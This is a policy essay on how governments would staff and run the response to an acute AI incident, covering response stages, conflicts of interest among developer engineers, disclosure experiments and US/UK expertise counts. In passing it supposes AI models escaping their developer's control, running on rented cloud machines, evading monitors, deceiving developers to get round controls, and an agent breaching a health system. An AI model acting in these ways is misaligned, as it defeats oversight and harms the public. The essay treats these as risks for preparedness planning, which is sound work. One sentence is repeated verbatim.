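# Who governments would rely on to run the response to an acute AI incident

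## What an acute AI incident is and which jobs a response must fill

An acute AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or threatens serious harm and somebody has to decide what to do within hours or days. The system might be helping an intruder move through a hospital's network, or acting outside the control of the company that built it. Some of the arrangements governments already have for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks carry over to such incidents, but the expertise carries over less easily. A handful of companies, known as developers, train and run the most capable AI models. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, observes that private companies control most of the information about what these systems can do and how they fail. A government might therefore have to respond with few people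 of its own who understand the system involved.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, caused real incidents in 2026. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that three US agencies had listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, responding to and recovering from such incidents.

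### Acute incidents, slow harms and routine faults

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides the best-known definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves death or damage of comparable severity. A disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A hazard is a situation in which harm could plausibly follow but has not, including near misses.

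These categories grade an event by how bad the harm is and whether it has happened yet, but not by how much time remains to respond. An acute incident may be a serious incident or only a serious hazard in the OECD's terms, and it is acute because there is little time to respond. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction by limiting its study of the US government to "time-sensitive" threats.

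Threatened harm has to count as an incident, because waiting for the damage can use up the time available to prevent it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give three conditions that together justify raising the alarm early: the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. Gomez and colleagues follow the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox must be reported. They found that, by contrast, most reporting duties under the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, begin only after harm has occurred.

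Slow harms, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", differ from acute incidents. Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That is grave, but it has no starting point and no moment when an official could declare it over. They would handle it as banks handle fraud losses, by watching the rate and escalating when it moves abnormally. When they applied their own escalation scheme to ten incidents, it worked reliably for events that had a definite start and were individually severe, but less well for harms that accumulated. The chatbot Grok is a less clear-cut case. At its peak it was producing roughly 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image was a moderate harm on their scale, but the case is nearer the acute end because somebody could have decided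 to stop the output that same day.

At the other edge, the company deals alone with routine faults such as an outage, a bad update, or a trick for getting round a model's safeguards that engineers patch by the evening. A fault stops being routine when serious harm becomes plausible and the company either cannot contain it within its own systems or needs powers and information that others hold. Nobody has agreed where that point lies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over a model should trigger an emergency response.

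### The stages of a response

Computer-security teams follow a standard cycle of preparation, detection, analysis, containment, eradication, recovery and review. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) maps most existing proposals for AI emergencies onto nearly the same steps. Once an event has begun, the response moves through detection, diagnosis, containment, recovery and review, though these stages overlap considerably.

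Detection starts with somebody noticing something odd and ends with somebody deciding whom to tell, and both steps depend heavily on the developer. According to Somani and colleagues, current methods rely on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by an emergency humanitarian worker, argues that an AI emergency would probably look at first like a generic outage or security failure. Legal deadlines help little in the opening hours. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU's code of practice for AI developers allows two days for incidents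 affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Diagnosis means establishing what the system did, whether it is still doing it and what it could do next. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blog post offered as an early-stage proposal, would devote the first six hours to preserving evidence. Responders would secure the logs, record which version of the model was running and keep the full sequence of prompts and outputs before anyone settled on an explanation. Different explanations call for different measures. A model that seems to have evaded its monitors may have done so, or the logging may have failed. An apparently new hacking technique may be a repetition of something in the training data. For critical infrastructure such as a power grid or a hospital, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security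 in these settings, adds that responders should also examine the sources a model drew on and its permissions to use other software. The decision-maker needs the competing explanations, with a level of confidence attached to each, before the investigation is complete.

Containment covers the measures that stop an incident from spreading. Developers have already used the mildest of them, restricting access to a model, in what *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as comparatively minor cases. Gruetzemacher's scale continues with cutting off networks and computing power, and ends with shutting down electricity supplies, which would cause catastrophic collateral damage, accepted in order to avert something worse. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers, which engineers install beforehand and which trip automatically, much as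 stock exchanges halt trading. Against a system that actively works to defeat the response, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate, authorised escalation. Officials make the difficult choice about a circuit breaker months earlier, when they set the trigger, whereas escalation requires them to judge during the incident how much harm to impose on bystanders, while the evidence is still thin.

Recovery depends on whether the cause of the incident is gone. Gruetzemacher separates containing a threat from neutralising it because authorities who lift restrictions too early have to start again. Engineers may be able to return a model to an earlier version known to be safe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this option among the tools still to be developed for AI incidents. Meanwhile, the services that relied on the model may have to be run by hand. Someone must then decide when to reopen and whose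 assurance to rely on.

Review establishes what happened and what should change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that reviewers avoid assigning blame, because people close to an incident disclose more when reviewers don't assign it. A government that also wanted to establish liability would probably need a separate inquiry.

### Deciding, advising and operating

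Running a response involves several jobs that need different people. The decision-maker is the person or body that has legal authority to order a measure and answers for it afterwards. A technical adviser tells the decision-maker what is happening and what each option would do, but has no power to order any of them. An operator has the access needed to inspect the AI system, restrict it or shut it down.

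In a routine fault, one company does all of this. Its executives decide on the advice of its engineers, and often the same engineers type the commands. An acute incident separates these jobs because the consequences fall on people outside the company. Xiyue's rule is "Experts diagnose, officials decide", and the reasoning seems right. Whether to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on is partly a question of economic cost, civil liberties and national security, which skill with neural networks does not settle. Officials also need the experts, because even a minister with every legal power cannot tell from a briefing whether a shutdown command reached every copy of a model.

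Proposals for reform tend to fill one of these jobs at a time. Chatham House would supply advisers by making AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, recognised technical authorities. It also calls for clearer emergency powers, which concern decision-makers, and suggests rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries, which would both advise and operate. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer notify a government agency within 24 hours and that the agency coordinate containment. This would provide a lead agency, the public body assigned to coordinate the response to a given kind of emergency, but the developer's engineers would presumably still operate the systems.

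### A model on rented computers

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simple test of readiness, in which an unreleased model is running on rented cloud computers outside its developer's control. Who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, whom should that agency consult, and what legal powers would it need? These questions are the same however the model got there.

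Several parties might each notice part of the incident. The cloud provider, the company that rents out the machines, would see an account using a lot of expensive chips and paying its bills, as a good customer would. A bank targeted by the model would see an intrusion. The developer might find signs of trouble in its own systems. Only the developer's staff, and perhaps a few outside testers with early access, would be likely to recognise the model, because nobody else had used it.

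Under California's law, at least, how quickly the government heard about an incident could depend more on the developer's goodwill than on its legal duties. According to Goodwin's summary, SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues consider this the law's only reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. So if the model on the rented machines had neither hurt nor deceived anyone, the developer might not have to report to the state, and if it had deceived its developer, the developer might still have 15 days to report. Where lives are at imminent risk, the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it requires disclosure to "an authority", which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, including a police force that has never dealt with an AI model.

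It is no clearer which department should own the response, because the event could look like a cyber intrusion, a crime or a failure of AI safety, and each description points to a different one. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre leads the defence against cyber threats. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, lists state actors, criminals, "hacktivists" and insiders as sources of those threats. It does not list a model acting with no person behind it, though POST does not claim the list is complete. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments assign a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and they rank coordination as the first thing to fix.

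The developer and the provider hold different logs. The developer has records of how the model behaved during training and internal use. The provider has records of who opened the account, how they paid and where the machines sent data. It may also be able to copy the machines' contents, though contracts and privacy law could restrict what it hands over. The provider's engineers could therefore reach the evidence without understanding it, while the developer's engineers would understand it but have no right to enter another company's machines. A government adviser would start without access to the machines or familiarity with the model.

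The quickest way to shut the model down would probably be for the provider to suspend the account voluntarily under its own terms of service. Even that calls for advice first, because cutting the power may destroy the record of what the model was doing and whether it had started other copies, while leaving it running to find out prolongs the danger. If the provider refused, or wanted the protection of an official order before cutting off a paying customer, a government would need legal authority that it may not have. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which urged the UK to acquire powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct them and restrict access to models in an acute incident. In November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* described new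 Californian and US federal proposals for emergency shutdowns, none of them yet law. If the machines were in another country, that country's government would have to issue the order.

Even if the shutdown works, someone still has to certify that no copies of the AI remain. The developer is best able to do this, but it also has a strong interest in the incident being over.

To estimate how much of this a capable government could improvise, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities, such as cutting off computing power, against a library of imagined crises. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were indispensable at once, and they judged that 12 of the 13 generally needed preparation. The figures are illustrative, as the team stresses, because a small group rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each rating. The pattern is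 still believable. They found existing institutions better able to handle cyber and biological crises, where governments have had practice.

### Who could fill the jobs

In the rented-computer case authority would lie with a government, knowledge with the developer and access with the cloud provider. Cloud providers matter as operators in incidents like this one, but a government looking for people to advise it, or to work on the model itself, would draw mainly on these groups:

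- Permanent officials in emergency, security and technology departments hold the legal authority or work directly for those who do.
- Government testing institutes, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, employ researchers who examine advanced models.
- National laboratories and publicly funded research centres have standing technical staff, many of them used to secret work.
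- The affected developer employs the people who trained the model and who control its normal operation.
- Rival developers employ people with closely comparable skills and no inside knowledge of the model in question.
- Academics and non-profit evaluators study and test models from outside, often with whatever access a developer grants them.
- Contractors, from cyber-response firms to consultancies, can supply staff at short notice for a fee.

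Most of these people could gain or lose from the outcome. A conflict of interest is a private stake, financial or professional, that could bias a person's advice or decisions. An engineer who owns shares in the affected developer has one, since an order to withdraw the model might lower the share price. An engineer at a rival firm also has one, since the firm might benefit from the same order. Academics may depend on a developer's grants, and officials may hope to work for a developer later. The term describes a person's position and does not imply misconduct.

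The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping aside from the matter. In an ordinary procurement decision this causes little disruption, because a colleague takes over. In the opening hours of an acute AI incident, the person who steps aside may be the only one present who can read the logs. Governments can then grant a waiver, which officially permits the person to take part but leaves the conflict in place. Whoever signs it therefore has to judge how badly the response needs that person and in which jobs.

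## The argument for and against relying on developers' staff

The argument for relying on a developer's staff is that containing an incident takes knowledge of the particular system, that the staff have this knowledge, and that they cannot pass it on within hours. If all three premises hold, a government has little choice about whom to call first. Each is partly true, but even together they justify less than a government in a hurry might suppose.

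### What the premises support

Knowledge of the particular system matters most for narrow measures. To cut off one misbehaving agent while a hospital's other services keep running, somebody has to know which permissions the agent holds, which version of the model it runs on and where else copies might be running. Broad measures, such as the network and power shutdowns on Gruetzemacher's scale, require much less of this knowledge, and the people who know how to carry them out are mostly not AI researchers. A government without the developer's help could still act, but only with broad measures that would disrupt services for everyone else who depends on the same infrastructure.

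*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes technical expertise in advanced AI to "a handful of companies". But some of the useful expertise is more ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, lists what a containment team needs to know: common ways of deploying agents, the tools for monitoring them, and publicly catalogued security weaknesses. Outsiders can learn all of this, and the study expects specialist AI response firms to emerge or existing cyber-response firms to take on the work. Such firms would suit incidents involving an agent that a business had bought and installed, but they would know much less about a model that its developer had never released.

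The claim that knowledge cannot be passed on in time is most true of what engineers learn over months of working with a model, such as which odd behaviours are normal for it. Much of the rest could be written down beforehand. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share their loss scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how serious harm could come about, so that governments can base response plans and exercises on them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests vetting outside experts in advance so that a company could call them in to help patch a model. But *AI Security Priorities* describes current response practices as fragmented and sometimes improvised, so for now the claim holds largely because little of this preparation has happened.

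Even if all three premises are true, they only support using the developer's staff as operators. If only its engineers know how to revoke a model's access, they should do it, but on someone else's order and preferably with an official watching the logs. To use the same engineers as technical advisers, a government also needs them to report candidly what they know, or needs a way to tell when they don't. To make them decision-makers, it would need them to weigh harm to bystanders as a public authority should, and to answer for the result. CNAS doubts they would weigh harm that way, because it thinks companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage such risks.

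### How advice becomes decision

It is harder to keep advisers out of the decision than an organisation chart suggests. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal, here the decision-maker, learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and her better-placed agent learns enough with probability e. When she remains uninformed, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. Before counting the cost of her own effort, her expected benefit is

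EB + (1 − E)eαB

where B is the value to her of her best option and α, which runs from just above 0 to 1, measures how well the agent's favourite option serves her. Suppose that a minister has a 10% chance of working out the right measure overnight and the developer's engineers have a 90% chance. The engineers then effectively choose in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), although the minister signs every order. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency and overload both shift real authority towards the agent, and an acute incident brings plenty of each.

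In this model, regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen in one way that involves no bribery or bad faith. An agency that gets its facts from a company will tend to approve what the company proposes, and will usually be right to, given what it knows. To avoid this, the agency needs to know more. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who waits for the agent's report before starting her own inquiry may have to accept it for lack of time, so a government has good reason to start investigating in parallel. They also distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify, from soft information, which it has to take as a suggestion. A complete set of logs is closer to hard information, while an engineer's judgement that "the model is contained" is closer to soft information.

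There is a respectable argument for letting the developer's staff decide rather than only advise. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their interests do not conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. This is because slanted advice loses information, whereas an agent who decides can use everything he knows. Keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme. The argument seems right for the first minutes of a fault inside the developer's own systems, when officials know almost nothing and everybody wants much the same thing. It is less persuasive for the decision to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on, where interests may diverge more.

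### Which way each conflict pushes

Legal liability and blame push developers' staff to look for causes outside the company, such as a customer's misuse or a faulty log, and discourage them from writing down early suspicions that a court might later read. The effect on containment is mixed, because a company facing claims for damages has reason to stop the harm quickly, but withdrawing a model may look like an admission of fault. The pressure is strongest on attribution (finding who or what caused the incident), and it may be greater for the engineer who approved the release than for the company. A developer can also postpone blame by staying silent. OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose that its agent had breached an Australian government health system, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), though the delay does not prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid blame.

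To protect its revenue and share value, a developer has reason to prefer the mildest plausible diagnosis, an isolated fault that engineers can patch, and the narrowest containment, perhaps switching off one feature and restoring it early. It would most like to trace the incident to something peculiar to one customer, because a flaw in the model itself would worry all the others. If the danger is great enough, shareholders want the model stopped as much as anyone does. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, even when the public loses more, so shareholders may reach that point too late.

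Staff of one developer have a conflict of interest when they advise on a competitor's model. They would gain from a serious diagnosis, a long withdrawal and a finding of negligence, but a finding that the flaw is common to all large models would bring restrictions on their own employer. They are therefore biased towards explanations specific to the competitor, and this bias is harder to spot than exaggeration. Rivals may also be lenient with each other if they expect their roles to be reversed in the next incident, and they may want to look inside the other company's systems for longer than the incident requires.

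The job an adviser expects to hold next can bias their advice. This applies to secondees, who are on loan to government from an employer, and to officials who hope to join a developer later. The bias probably leads to hedging more than to outright falsehood. An adviser might keep the diagnosis open for longer than the evidence warrants, recommend containment that the future employer would accept, and leave attribution to the final report.

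A shared professional outlook can bias advisers even when they have no financial stake. People with the same training tend to look for the same causes. Engineers may see a technical fault where the cause was a management decision to release early, and may give little thought to how a shutdown would affect a hospital ward. Researchers who have spent years worrying about loss of control may see it in an ordinary malfunction and recommend drastic containment. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the adviser's professional circle. Recusal does little to correct this, because the replacement often comes from the same circle, and officials who consult nobody else may adopt the outlook themselves.

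### How much do such interests distort advice?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides unusually good evidence, because it asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs and records their financial ties. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Compared with members who had no ties, members with ties only to the drug's sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias. These are correlations, and they may arise because companies recruit advisers who already think well of their products.

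Other work on the same committees is less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* finds a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval when it uses the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict, and a negative relation when it uses a broader one. Members' votes were more closely related to their level of expertise. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviews 18 studies and finds mixed evidence about voting members. The evidence about members of the public who spoke at meetings was consistent, and those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. A government might conclude that it should choose which of a developer's engineers to consult, because engineers sent by the company are more like the public speakers than the committee members.

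Excluding interested experts can also do harm. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li estimated that excluding reviewers with close links to an applicant's work would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This is the nearest real parallel to the choice between insiders and outsiders, but the reviewers were mostly just fond of a research field, whereas developers' staff could lose their savings if a decision went against their company.

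Defenders of relying on developers' staff argue that everyone, including the developer, wants the incident to end. This is convincing while the harm is visible and growing, but less so once there are few visible signs of it, when a developer may be content for officials to declare the incident over. Defenders also argue that specialists have reputations to protect, since AI research is a small field and someone who misled a government might never regain their colleagues' trust. But concern for reputation only deters errors that somebody can later identify as dishonest, and Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that bias from conflicts of interest is more often unintentional. Specialists who believe their own reassurances would not be deterred by the fear of being exposed.

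The best reply is that others can check the advice. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find fault, and independent evaluators have less at stake. The FDA results give this some support, if ties to competing companies do tend to cancel out. But both rivals and evaluators need access to the evidence, and in the first hours they may have only what the developer gives them.

### Disclosure as a remedy

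The cheapest safeguard is to let conflicted advisers speak and have them declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when advisers do. They assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. Estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave a written suggestion. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator learned this in only one of them. The true average was $18.16. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in full:

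| Condition | Adviser's private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Conflict, undisclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers went about $3 above their own private estimates when their conflict was secret and about $7 above when it was public. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Estimators discounted the advice by roughly $2.50 more under disclosure, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average guess was almost perfect only because students generally undervalued the jars and the inflated advice pulled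 their guesses up. Individual guesses varied widely, so the typical error grew. The fall in earnings just missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Cain describes a second study with 261 people that removed some of these oddities. Participants estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, kept the same partner for four rounds and received feedback. Advisers with a conflict of interest again inflated their advice most when they had to disclose it. Sunita Sah repeated the main study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and reported in 2019 that the effect on advisers replicated, but that there was little or no support for the supposed effects on the people they advised.

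Other experimenters disagree. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found deception and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure, and no sign that advisers thought deceiving more acceptable once they had disclosed. Others found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build reputations (Koch and Schmidt), when the audience could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang), and where professional norms put the client first (Sah). Cain and Banker reply that disclosure worked in these experiments because lying was easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers a narrow range containing the true value, so anyone who gave a figure outside it was plainly lying.

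This reply matters a good deal for AI incidents, where competing explanations may remain plausible for days and an engineer who prefers the reassuring one can always defend it. Officials could make lying easier to detect by asking for claims that someone can check within hours, such as a list of every machine that has run the model.

Officials could make lying easier to detect by asking for claims that somebody can check within hours, such as a list of every machine the model has run on.

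Warnings also offer listeners only limited protection. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestions came from a person trying to push them in that direction. The suggestions still strongly swayed these students, and the warnings made no significant difference. Experts may fare no better. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, most of a medical journal's peer reviewers felt sure that they could correct for a disclosed conflict of interest, but most did not change their assessments when they learned of one. It would therefore help if officials wrote down their own view before hearing the developer's, and discussed the advice after the adviser had left the room.

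Disclosing conflicts of interest is more useful before an incident, when a government is deciding whom to have on call. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict, though it has generally failed where they could not. A professor who might join an emergency roster can sell shares in advance, but the engineer who trained the model cannot avoid the conflict in the same way, because they will still work for its developer during the incident.

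### When a biased insider is still the better adviser

An invented example shows how much an insider would have to conceal to cancel out the advantage of knowing more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of posing a real danger. Missing a real danger does 10 units of harm, and shutting the model down needlessly does 2. The decision-maker does whatever the adviser recommends.

If an independent adviser is right 70% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 for missed dangers plus 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 for needless shutdowns, or 1.08. An honest insider who is right 95% of the time reduces the expected loss to 0.18. If the insider conceals a share q of the dangers he detects, the expected loss rises by 0.2 × 0.95 × 10 × q, to 0.18 + 1.9q. This reaches 1.08 when q is about 0.47, so the insider is the better adviser as long as he conceals less than about 47% of the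 dangers he detects.

The result depends heavily on the independent adviser's accuracy. If he were right 85% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.54 and the insider would lose his advantage once he concealed about 19% of dangers. Better public expertise makes a government much less dependent on the insider's honesty. The direction of the bias also matters, because a needless shutdown is a smaller loss here than a missed danger. A rival with the insider's accuracy who raised false alarms would remain better than the original independent adviser until he did so in about 59% of the cases he knew to be safe.

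A government could ask both advisers and shut the model down if either reports danger. If their errors are independent, the expected loss is 0.566 + 0.57q, or about 0.84 at the point where the two advisers are equally good alone. Asking both has a lower expected loss than relying on either one when the insider conceals between roughly 29% and 90% of dangers, but it leads to a needless shutdown in about a third of the cases where there is no danger.

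In practice, q is the hardest value to estimate. Nobody knows it during an incident, and it probably rises with what the insider stands to lose, so it may be highest when the danger is greatest. Real advisers also express degrees of confidence, change their minds as evidence arrives and recommend measures short of a shutdown. The benefit of a second opinion depends on the two advisers making different mistakes. If the independent adviser sees only the logs that the developer hands over, both may miss the same danger.

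## Counts and interviews: where the expertise sits

A government with enough specialists of its own could use the developer's staff only as operators and get its advice elsewhere. The United States does not have enough, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The study reviews the groups that could supply people in an AI emergency and concludes that the great majority of the technical expertise lies outside the federal government, and that private companies have more of it than anyone else.

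### How the researchers drew the map

The researchers interviewed current and former US officials, consulted experts outside government and searched public information. They were looking for people who could diagnose a failing AI system, judge what it might do next, contain it and repair it. They sorted the skills involved into eight categories:

- Foundational research and safety engineering develops ways to understand and control AI systems.
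- Model evaluation and red-teaming probes models for weaknesses and examines them after something goes wrong.
- Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when several models interact.
- Engineering and hardware work includes monitoring computing power, restoring earlier versions and shutting systems down.
- Adversarial defence protects models from theft and tampering, and removes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger.
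- Application-layer security protects products built on a model from users and documents that try to manipulate it.
- Data integrity and forensics traces contaminated training data.
- Systems safety and risk governance checks a model's controls against official standards.

The study matches these categories to seven imagined crises, such as a backdoor in the AI system defending a power grid. Model evaluators are on the list for all seven and foundational researchers for six. The matching is probably rough, because application-layer security is on none of the lists even though one crisis begins with someone tricking a commercial model into helping to make a pathogen. The scenarios also cannot show that a government needs AI specialists, because the researchers selected crises in which they expected such specialists to make a substantial difference.

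No complete register of these people exists, even within government. The study cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. Companies are reluctant to describe theirs. The interviewees were people willing to discuss the subject, not a random sample, and specialists may tend to think government should employ more people in their field. The study describes its map of outside expertise as a best guess. The main finding could hold even if the map contains large errors, but the comparisons between groups depend much more on the interviewees' judgement.

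### What each group could offer

The best-known federal team is CAISI, which one interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI. It had just over 20 staff in late 2025, with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, but some later resigned or took the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. The National Security Agency has an AI Security Center, whose size is hard to estimate because its work is secret.

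The Department of Energy's national laboratories may be the most underrated group. One interviewee said that they had more expertise than people generally realised and that their staff shortages were less severe, though they too struggled to recruit. Their researchers already work on nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The laboratories have access to some of OpenAI's models through a partnership with the company, so they are not fully independent of developers.

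According to the study, federally funded research and development centres are the easiest group outside government to mobilise. These centres, which include MITRE, the RAND Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are independent organisations with long-term government sponsors. Many of their staff already have security clearances, and the centres already have contracts with agencies. However, they are too few to handle a large crisis alone.

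Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ "hundreds" of researchers on safety and security, a figure that the study does not break down. These researchers cover almost all eight categories and have worked with the models most likely to be involved in a crisis. But they are expensive, many own shares in their employer, and many are not US citizens. Their employers may also refuse to lend them during a crisis, when the companies need them most.

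Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services employ more US citizens in security jobs and have experience protecting systems at scale. Some have also invested in developers, so their staff have a conflict of interest too. Smaller companies could help with particular systems. If a military drone malfunctioned, for example, engineers at the defence start-ups Anduril or Shield AI might be more useful than people who train chatbots.

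University researchers often have deep technical knowledge, and doctoral students are less likely to own shares in a developer. According to the study, the academic calendar also leaves gaps for government service, though these would help more with planned secondments than with an emergency during term. Academics are also scattered across many departments and less used to operational pressure.

Non-profit groups such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and METR specialise in severe risks that companies may neglect, including loss of control. Their few staff may be easier to recruit because they tend to want to serve the public and expect less pay. Some independent researchers also have rare skills, but a hiring system that looks for advanced degrees may reject them.

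A US government that needed impartial advice within hours would probably do best to start with the national laboratories and the federally funded centres. Their staff would usually know less about the particular model than the developer's staff, so they could more easily question the developer's account than produce their own.

### Staff, budgets and pay

IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, with $10 million from its regular appropriation and the rest from part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work assigned to it by the administration's AI Action Plan, and $84 million to do all of it. In June 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, which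 would cover little more than IFP's minimal version.

Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on CAISI. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave the British institute almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The ratios differ because Transformer included the loan in CAISI's funding and ABC News did not, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. In a recruitment notice for its director, the AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, which it describes as the largest government technical team in the field.

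| Employer | Relevant staff | Annual funding | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Slightly over 20 (late 2025) | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale (2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million (2026, implied) | Up to £145,000 in one advertisement |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | "Hundreds" in safety and security (late 2025) | No comparable figure | Seven or eight figures for top researchers |

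The pay gap is widest for the most sought-after people. A researcher who earns $1 million at a developer makes about five times the top ordinary federal salary, though agencies can pay somewhat more under special rules. The Institute for Law & AI study cites an article from Booz Allen, a government contractor, for its figure on top researchers' pay, and that figure is a poor guide to what a typical safety engineer earns.

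The study argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, which is one reason it prefers surge staffing, or bringing in outside experts for a short period. The pay ceiling seems a bigger obstacle than the total cost. IFP assumes that each CAISI employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so 200 would cost $70 million, a small sum for the federal government. Finding 200 suitable people who would accept the salary is harder. IFP's $84 million would mostly pay for testing models and monitoring progress, so a reserve of emergency responders would probably cost extra.

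### Why headcount misleads

Many AI emergencies would also be emergencies of another kind. If a model had helped someone design a pathogen, responders would need to include people who understood the model, people who understood the disease, and ideally a few who understood both. The study's interviewees said that world-class expertise in both AI and a second field was exceedingly rare. The US government has many cybersecurity specialists but relatively few who also know AI, and one interviewee described an acute shortage of people who can manage projects combining the two. The same interviewee said that biology experts were still leaving government. Officials can bring together specialists from different fields, but learning each other's technical language usually takes longer than a crisis lasts, according to the study.

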